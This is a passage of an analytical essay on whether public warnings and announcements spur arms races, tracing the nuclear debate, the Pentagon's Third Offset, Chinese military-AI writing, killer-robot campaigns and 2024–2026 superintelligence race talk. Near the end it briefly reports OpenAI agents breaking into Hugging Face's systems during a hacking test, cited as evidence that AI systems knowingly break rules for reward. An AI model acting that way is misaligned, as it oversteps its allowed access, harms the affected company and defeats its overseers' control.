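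The article did start a debate. The September/October issue of *Foreign Affairs* printed replies by Peter Flory, a senior Pentagon official, and by Podvig and Arbatov, under the heading "Does Washington Really Have (or Want) Nuclear Primacy?" But the navy went ahead with the fuse, and the government finished upgrading the W76 warheads at the end of 2018. Few voters anywhere had an opinion about the fuse. Neutron bombs had been easier to stop, perhaps because Germans could picture them exploding in their own towns.

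In another letter to the *Financial Times*, on 31 March, William Stormont defended Lieber and Press on different grounds. He said that Russia's leaders didn't need American academics to tell them about their military decline, which the loss of the submarine *Kursk* had already exposed. Good evidence suggests he was right about the military. Russian commanders had publicly doubted as early as 1998 that their submarines could evade American detection, and a top general had called the early-warning satellites "hopelessly outdated". Lieber and Press used formulas that analysts had worked with for decades. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had published its own simulation of an American strike on Russia's nuclear forces, an option that it said American war plans had traditionally included. The Russian general staff also knew its own patrol schedules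 and radar coverage far better than two professors did.

The article was therefore harmless as a source of technical detail. It may still have been an attention hazard, because most of the people who decide budgets are not military planners. A finance minister may never have read the general staff's calculations, or may have taken them for the usual pleading for money. An alarming estimate from the rival's own side is harder to dismiss. Arbatov's account of dismayed officials and Shlykov's remark about Putin's prestige both suggest that the article drew attention in this way. It had little visible effect on production, however, which suggests that Putin's government had a settled idea of how many missiles it needed and could afford.

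An accurate warning can also make a first strike less tempting, if the threatened state responds by making its forces harder to destroy. Safranchuk argued that encouraging Russia to shore up mutual assured destruction was more realistic than relying on American goodwill. Russia could do this without new warheads by sending more submarines to sea. Other remedies are more dangerous, since a state that keeps its missiles ready to launch at the first warning of an attack may launch them by mistake.

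### Finding submarines

The argument has since moved from accuracy to detection. Lieber and Press noted in 2006 that the United States was getting better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, but their model didn't depend on this because it assumed that Russia's were at their bases. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* (2019) concluded that neither country could yet reliably locate the other's submarines, bombers and mobile missiles once they were on the move. Better sensors, and AI that can search their data quickly, might change that.

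It would be harder to argue that military planners already know what is in an article if it described secret technology. Russia's leaders could see in 2006 that their submarines were tied up in port, but they couldn't see a secret American method of finding submarines at sea. A scholar who described a workable method might tell the Russian navy something new.

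## Military AI, 2014–2026: American announcements and Chinese plans

On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, warned in a speech in California that the country's lead in military technology was eroding, and announced a Pentagon effort to maintain it. According to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014), he wanted weapons that would exploit robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, and he planned to ask businesses and universities for help. The effort became known as the Third Offset.

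An offset strategy makes up for an enemy's advantages with better technology and new ways of using it, rather than by matching the size of its forces. American officials counted two earlier offset strategies against the larger Soviet army, the first based on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and the second on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Now they were worried about China and Russia, whose long-range missiles and air defences would make it hard for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe.

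Hagel's list didn't include AI by name, but his deputy, Robert Work, soon made it central. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he described machines that would find patterns in intelligence data, help commanders decide, assist individual soldiers and fight alongside them. He also described weapons that could keep working under cyber attack. He expected the next budget to include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations.

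### Why the Pentagon announced it

Work wanted to discourage China and Russia from starting a war, and a weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows something about it. His model was Assault Breaker, an American programme to destroy tanks far behind the front with guided weapons. In *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015), he recalled that the Soviets watched its successful test in 1982. By 1984 the head of their General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, had concluded that such weapons could be as destructive as tactical nuclear ones. Work counted this as a success for deterrence, but Ogarkov was using the American weapons to argue for more spending on Soviet ones, so the test also encouraged racing.

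Work also used publicity to build support at home. His ideas were unpopular in the Pentagon at first, and the White House didn't want officials to describe China as a potential adversary. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) describes how he used the story of the two earlier offsets to win over colleagues. He also needed Congress to keep funding the effort after the next election, and he needed help from technology companies. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he said that businesses were driving the advances in AI, so the Pentagon had to tell them which problems it wanted solved.

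Work's rule was to "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage". Breaking Defense (2015) guessed that the concealed part would be mostly offensive cyber, space and electronic warfare. It also reported Work's claim that the Pentagon hadn't discussed stealth until 1989, though Harold Brown, then defence secretary, had announced in 1980 that American engineers could build aircraft that radar could barely detect.

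Work expected others to copy what he did reveal. In the 1970s American planners had chosen technologies they thought the Soviet Union couldn't match, but anyone could buy or develop commercial AI. "If people are chasing our exhaust, that's okay with me," Work said, provided the United States stayed in front. He added that China was already investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. If he was right, the announcement can't have started the Chinese effort, though he was asking for money and had a reason to stress the threat.

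### A study of 140 Chinese articles

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) is the most thorough study of how Chinese strategists reacted. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140 from 1988 to 2022, reviewed each one, and used software to count the words. The authors were mainly officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

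The earliest article, from 1988, was about software to help commanders make decisions. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, described rapid American progress and thought China should have "some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone else wrote on the subject until 2015. The number of articles then rose quickly, though it never passed 25 in a year. Ninety of the 140, or 64 per cent, mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined.

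Some Chinese writers cite American plans as a reason for China to move quickly. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), wrote in 2017 that the United States and other military powers had released the Third Offset to widen their lead, and that "China urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University wrote in 2016 that countries that started late could still close the gap in earlier kinds of modernisation, but that AI was different: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." This is a milder form of the later claim that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Jervis thought this kind of fear was the most likely to make a state act at once.

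A few authors disagreed. In 2022 Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that officers who reformed the army based on a vague idea of AI would cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such doubts are rare in the sample, but people who doubt the value of military AI are less likely to write about it.

These quotations are good evidence that Chinese writers used the Third Offset to argue for faster work, but weaker evidence that it changed a decision, because Zeng could read only open publications, not internal military papers. Wang's employer sold electronics to the army and stood to gain from the spending he recommended. Ovchinnikov had invoked the Pentagon in much the same way when he wanted money for Soviet genetics.

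The rise in numbers could also have other causes. Part of it may be a change of vocabulary, since an engineer writing about unmanned aircraft or automated command in 2005 might not have put "intelligent" in the title, and Zeng's search would have missed the article. Chinese articles about AI in medicine or farming surely multiplied after 2016 too, and the Pentagon is not a plausible cause of that increase. The 64 per cent also needs to be compared with the figure for other military subjects, because Chinese officers often measure themselves against the American armed forces whatever the subject. If articles about tanks mention the United States as often, the figure is weak evidence about AI.

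### How the Third Offset looked in Beijing

*A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017) suggests that Chinese analysts didn't at first see the Third Offset as mainly a plan for AI. It reports that Chinese newspapers and journals had published hundreds of papers on the strategy since 2014, few of which can be in Zeng's sample of only 140 articles from more than three decades. Fan, a retired senior colonel who had worked at the army's Academy of Military Science, lists spacecraft, underwater drones, hypersonic aircraft, lasers and "smart weapons" among the technologies he thought the strategy was about, but never mentions artificial intelligence. By 2020, two authors in Zeng's sample were describing the Third Offset as a 2016 plan with AI as its key technology. They had the date wrong by two years and may have been reading later events into the strategy.

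Fan's colleagues also disagreed about whether to believe the announcement. Some, who believed the Second Offset had helped to ruin the Soviet economy, thought the announcement was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race they would lose. This gave them a reason not to race. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weakness, and a third group took it at face value. Fan expected China to avoid a tit-for-tat response and to develop the technologies it needed most, including unmanned systems.

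Russia reacted differently to the same announcement. RSIS (2017), a research institute in Singapore, found that the technologies in the Third Offset had long worried Russian strategists. Russia responded partly by relying more on nuclear weapons, which it already had in large numbers.

Robert Work and his former aide Greg Grant later argued that China had been pursuing an offset strategy of its own for about thirty years, and that the Third Offset was meant to disrupt it. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) summarises their report. They were defending their own policy, but China's missile programme does go back that far.

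### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The game is more than 2,000 years old and comes from China, where the match made AI a subject of general conversation. In May 2017 the program also beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. (Zeng dates both matches to early 2016.)

Chinese officers saw a military use immediately. The most cited and most downloaded of Zeng's 140 articles, which Hu wrote with two colleagues in 2016, explains how AlphaGo works and how similar methods might help commanders. DeepMind had given them plenty of information by describing the program in *Nature* that January. Elsewhere Hu named another inspiration, Deep Green, an American military project, begun years before the Third Offset, to predict the course of a battle.

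DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner, wasn't building a weapon or responding to the Pentagon when it developed AlphaGo. The program's success would still have interested any army that followed the news. If AlphaGo would have set off the same Chinese discussion without Hagel's speech, the speech brought that discussion forward by at most 16 months.

In October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for government research. Several Chinese strategists took the two documents to mean that the United States was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017 China's State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also called for AI in military command, war games and equipment, and made cooperation between civilian and military researchers one of six main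 tasks. The American analysts Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania soon pointed out how closely the plan's goals and recommendations followed the American documents.

Zeng concludes that China swiftly copied the American approach. This is persuasive as an explanation of the 2017 plan's form, but less persuasive as an explanation of why China made the plan at all, since he notes that Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016. In May 2016, five months before the White House documents, Chinese ministries issued a three-year plan for the AI industry, which ran to 2018. A successor would probably have appeared then anyway, so the American documents brought the 2017 plan forward by about a year at most. There is no basis for a similar estimate for secret military projects, because the Chinese government doesn't publish their budgets or starting dates.

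### Alarm in Washington

The State Council published its plan openly, and American researchers posted a full English translation online within two weeks. American officials and analysts were now reading a rival's announcement and calling for more money. Some commentators had called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. In 2019 Politico asked whether the United States was about to have another Sputnik moment.

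A critic writing in The Intercept that summer collected examples. Politico had quoted Kania's warning that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, far more than the American government. Pete Buttigieg, then a candidate for president, said that China could soon "run circles around us". Facebook and Google used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation. But the Tianjin figure was an announced target for a fund, and the city might not spend that much. Later that year researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that all levels of Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, about as much as Washington planned to spend in 2020.

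Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as chairman and Work as vice-chairman. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Work, who had argued for the Third Offset partly because of Chinese robotics, was now citing a Chinese plan that borrowed from American documents. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, and the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026.

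The Pentagon asked for less than $1 billion for AI in its 2022 budget and $1.8 billion for 2024. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly aircraft. That category is much broader, so the 2024 and 2026 requests aren't directly comparable. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a literature review, traces talk of an AI cold war largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. China's military modernisation gave the Pentagon reason enough to buy drones, but China's 2017 AI plan made it easier to argue for AI in particular.

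### Warnings about killer robots

While the two governments were announcing plans, activists were campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity. They warned that if any major power went ahead with such weapons, an arms race was almost inevitable, and the weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles. In November 2017 the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. Millions of people watched it online.

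If warnings advertise weapons, this film should have done so, since it showed governments and terrorists a specific and cheap way to kill. The dates don't support the idea for the two leading powers:

| Date | Warnings | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | | China buys the Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars by itself |
| April 2013 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots begins | |
| July 2015 | Open letter | |
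| October 2016 | | United States flies a swarm of 103 small drones, and announces it in January 2017 |
| November 2016 | | CETC shows its own swarm of 67 |
| June 2017 | | CETC flies 119 |
| November 2017 | *Slaughterbots* | |

China had an autonomous weapon about two decades before the letter, and both countries had flown swarms before the film. The first Chinese swarm appeared before the Pentagon announced its own, so that announcement can't have prompted it either. CETC may well have flown 119 drones to beat the American figure, but a record attempt is a small part of a weapons programme.

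Terrorists are a harder case because, like al-Qaeda, they lack a ministry's research staff. Islamic State was already dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016, so it did not need the film *Slaughterbots* to think of a drone attack. An attack with drones that recognise faces would still be beyond most such groups. No one has publicly traced an attack to the film, though a group that took the idea from it might leave no evidence.

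The campaign did little to slow development of the weapons. In April 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and it defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would have covered few real designs. The American commission rejected a worldwide ban in 2021, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly voted by large majorities for talks, but governments had not agreed on a treaty by October 2026.

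Protest did affect one company, Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, which Work had set up the year before to analyse video from military drones with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but the Pentagon gave the work to other companies, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. Opponents of the neutron bomb had been able to put pressure on a president who was already uneasy about it, whereas Google's employees could only take their own firm out of a project that had other suppliers.

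### Plans and purchases up to 2026

By the mid-2020s each side could learn more from the other's purchases than from its speeches. CSET researchers examined thousands of requests for proposals for AI work that the Chinese army had published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are better evidence than journal articles because they show what the army wanted to buy, though they leave out secret projects and some of the products may never have worked. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), by three CSET experts, discusses what China's rapid adoption of AI means for American security.

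In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that the department should worry more about moving too slowly than about imperfectly aligned systems, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes agreements between American arms manufacturers and leading AI companies to adapt the AI companies' models for military use.

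Fujimoto and Benz think arms control isn't ready for military AI. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can show what an AI system will do. Even a government willing to publish a great deal about its military AI would therefore have trouble proving its assurances to a rival.

Chinese reactions to American AI haven't all pointed towards a race. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind and about losing control of what citizens read. They responded with rules for generative AI to protect stability at home. Chinese military policy points more clearly towards a race. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, writes that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future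 balance of power, and that President Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentisation", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces.

Wang Li's 2017 argument is still in use. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a Fudan University article, concludes that American military AI obliges China to strengthen its own, while the two countries look for common rules. But Wang was reacting to a strategy paper and a few experiments. A Chinese planner in 2026 can point to American contracts, budgets and weapons in service, and would have much the same case even if the Pentagon stopped making speeches.

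## Superintelligence, 2014–2026: whether talk of a race creates one

While the Pentagon was talking about drones and faster decisions, some people in Silicon Valley claimed that the first country to build superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, could dominate all the others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, would come before superintelligence.

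According to Mateusz's post for Convergence Analysis, *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". People usually argue that a lead could grow this large because AI would take over the work of improving AI. Each generation would help design a better one, so a laboratory that started a few months ahead might finish years ahead.

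### From a book to a Manhattan Project

American officials and executives had talked about a race since China published its 2017 AI plan, but they seldom said what the winner would get. Mateusz thinks this changed in 2024, mainly because of two essays. In June, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in the race, and that American laboratories were practically handing it their secrets. He expected some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

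In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommended an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. It would offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became democracies, and those that refused would face a military with superior AI.

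A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent, because it raced against a German bomb that Germany decided in 1942 not to build.

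*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, also took superintelligence seriously but rejected an American rush to build it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeded. They also feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind. They called this gamble "global Russian roulette", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). In January, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

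*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published that April, describes such a race. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, summarises the plot. By September 2027 AI does all AI research, and progress is 50 times faster than in 2025. The American and Chinese governments each take over their laboratories, which hide their best models. Most other countries learn of the race only when a whistleblower talks to the *New York Times*, and by then they can't stop it.

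### Why they published

Kokotajlo and his colleagues anticipated the objection that *AI 2027*, their story about a race, might help to start one. In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The footnote makes their intention clear, but a foreign ministry could still take the scenario as a reason to race. The scenario also had a large audience, and jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* describes it as writing that went so viral it became an event. The best argument for publishing it is that if the race would otherwise begin in secret, as it does in the plot, hardly anyone outside the two governments could object in time.

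Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner thought perhaps a few hundred people in the world realised what was coming, which suggests that he wrote to increase that number. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. But he predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and a famous essay about AGI could contribute to that.

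He also had money at stake. He had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Transformer puts the firm's holdings at more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. These investments would gain value if governments and companies took his advice. His argument could still be right, but this is a reason not to treat his alarm as disinterested evidence about China.

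Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal for a reason similar to Robert Work's for revealing the Third Offset. They wanted the great powers to use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

Racing for a decisive advantage makes sense only if the advantage would last. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that it would. In a letter that the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes, he argues that Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, and would probably follow closely if an American company built superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the bomb. An advantage that isn't decisive immediately might therefore never become decisive.

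Mateusz points out that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who live with Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. The island is a weak example, as he partly admits, since no industrial country has much to gain from it. A government that believed its survival was at stake would try harder.

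Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle, because China can retaliate. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues contrast these analysts with the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a government that is about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first, and both sides have a reason to neglect safety. The argument is sound if governments are convinced of that advantage. Rendall and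 colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

### The case against race talk

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worries that the story could become true, because Beijing may start the project Washington fears if it comes to believe that Washington is trying to gain permanent dominance.

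Transformer's investigation, from spring 2026, follows the story across companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the government on AI policy, including in requests for data centres and looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language from Anthropic and Google.

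The investigation draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Rendall and colleagues list the paper as "When the chips are down", unpublished and dated 28 April 2026. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the author works. The foundation also financed RAND and CSET, two of the research organisations that the investigation credits with shaping President Biden's policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The investigation criticises some of its funder's grantees, which counts in its favour. But it criticises Meta, Nvidia and the investors around Trump at least as harshly, and the foundation has long worried about risks that those companies play down.

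The critique also rests on fewer people than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper, wrote an article in The Wire China with the researcher Kristy Loke, and is a main authority for Rendall and colleagues on this point. But two of those colleagues had already doubted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race was under way. Hashim is the expert whom an article in Responsible Statecraft quotes as saying that lobbyists bring up China because it works.

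Critics connect several American policies with race talk, and the dates support the connection only in part.

| Policy | How its supporters used China | Reason to doubt that race talk caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exports of advanced chips, October 2022 | Some officials feared that China would reach AGI first | Officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, which came out a month later |
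| Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, 2024 | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would help China take the lead | Companies also made ordinary economic arguments against it |
| Repeal of Biden's order on AI, January 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had proved the repeal right | Trump had promised the repeal before the election, and R1 came out on the day he signed it |
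| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Officials put "Winning the Race" in the title | The administration already wanted fewer rules |

The essays of 2024 and 2025 can't have caused the chip controls, which came 20 months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. But Transformer reports that fear of a Chinese lead in AGI was already part of the reason for the controls. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that Biden's senior officials had told them privately that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. This is better evidence than a speech because the officials weren't speaking for quotation. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports the same fear among people in and around the Trump White House.

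A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* sees the race mostly as "a rationalization of policy" after the fact, and doubts that it motivates most of what Washington does. The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI fits this description. But a good excuse can still change what a government does. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. He may exaggerate his influence, but a single governor's veto defeated SB 1047, so an argument that sways one person can matter in such cases.

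Race talk therefore probably helped companies avoid regulation, but it did less to produce racing in the strict sense. Congress didn't fund the project the commission wanted. The nearest thing was the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which Trump compared with the Manhattan Project in his order, but its purpose was to use AI for scientific research. Trump also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip that Biden's rules had kept out. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Dubach similarly argues in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* have been more accurate about computing and electricity than about governments.

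### AGI in Chinese plans

China's AI+ initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, is the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is meant to spread AI through industry, raise growth and help the country cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions AGI only as something for which the country will "explore development paths". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign in 2025 of a Manhattan-type project. In 2026 Transformer found no concerted move to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would need.

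The few words in the five-year plan may not be due to the American essays, because the Politburo had already told officials to pay attention to developing general artificial intelligence in April 2023, 14 months before Aschenbrenner's essay. The obvious reason is ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier. The Chinese term is also less dramatic than the English one, since it can equally mean "general-purpose" AI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks an AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

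Chinese scholars also knew about superintelligence without the American essays. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects their remarks. One warned that a future superintelligence might see people as people see ants. In 2023 Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI with nuclear technology and said humankind might have done better never to discover uranium. The essays were therefore an attention hazard at most. Bostrom defines information hazards as risks from true information, so if the claim that China is racing is false, it isn't an information hazard, though it may still provoke China.

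If the American essays did put AGI into the 15th five-year plan, they got it into a plan at most five years early, because the next one isn't due until 2031. They have hardly brought spending forward so far, since the phrase commits the government to nothing in particular.

Some evidence points the other way. The heads of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have said they want to build AGI, and by October 2025 NBC News was reporting that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement that it would invest 1 trillion yuan in AI, and a report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. But the investment is for the whole AI industry, not specifically for AGI, and Beijing could have given the travel advice to protect commercial secrets.

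It is also hard to tell whether China prefers its strategy or has no choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on AGI. If those shortages are the main obstacle, China might race once it could buy enough chips, and the H200 sales will partly test this. Published plans don't rule out a secret project either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was enlarging its own programme. But an AGI project on the American scale would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

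The chip controls seem to have provoked a clearer Chinese response than any essay. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that they are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* warns of a snowball effect, in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. If race talk helped bring about the controls, it has affected China mainly through them.

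Talk of a race may itself have mattered most to Chinese people who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Gaidar had made a similar complaint about pro-Western Russians in 2006. Both are second-hand accounts from people with a stake in the argument.

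### The companies' own race

American companies would be building more powerful AI even if nobody in Washington had heard of a decisive strategic advantage, because they are competing for customers and investors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think this is the only race to AGI under way. In a working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He thinks only money and physical limits constrain either of them.

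Companies are spending far more on AI than any government has offered. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited an estimate that the big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI that year. Alibaba had planned to spend a little over $50 billion across three years, and had promised to exceed that. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan said that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry were running other races, such as making models more efficient.

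Profit also explains why Chinese companies give away so many of their models, since free models win users from richer competitors. The Chinese government would hardly let anyone download these models if it thought they would soon determine which country dominated the world.

Commercial competition doesn't explain why legislators hold back from regulating AI, and race talk may have sped up the companies by discouraging regulation. California's SB 1047 would have required them to test their most powerful models before release. The leading companies already ran their own tests, so the law would probably have delayed a model by weeks, or perhaps a few months. Even if the governor vetoed it entirely out of fear of China, the veto brought American models forward by no more than that.

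### Mythos Preview and Astra

In 2026 the companies gave governments something more concrete to react to. In the spring Anthropic publicised dangerous hacking abilities in its model Claude Mythos Preview. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Truman's 1950 announcement of the hydrogen bomb programme was similar, because a rival learned from it what the Americans could do, or soon would, but not how.

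In July, between the two announcements, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The incident alarmed people for a reason unrelated to China. Rendall and colleagues cite reports of it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward.

By July the US government was using export controls to restrict the most advanced closed American models, just as the Chinese firms Z.ai and Moonshot released several capable open ones, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). The controls came after Anthropic's announcement and may have been a response to it, but the only evidence here is the order of events. The government had also been relaxing its controls on chips, which Chinese laboratories need to build such models themselves.

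There is no public sign that Beijing responded with a new spending programme. Chinese officials had finished the Five-Year Plan before either announcement, and Chinese companies kept releasing their models. A secret response is possible. Beria's letter of 1950, which shows how quickly Moscow reacted to Truman's announcement, became public only decades later.

Several people who had warned of a race now asked for a slower one. In July Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China and a deal between the major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo wanted AI companies to publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that outside groups could check on the companies. In September Amodei, who had recommended the entente two years earlier, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace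 the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had written in favour of actions that would speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals.

Trump refused to slow AI development. He said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After years of hearing about the race from company executives, he used it as an argument against some of them when they asked for restraint.

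### From Washington to Shenzhen

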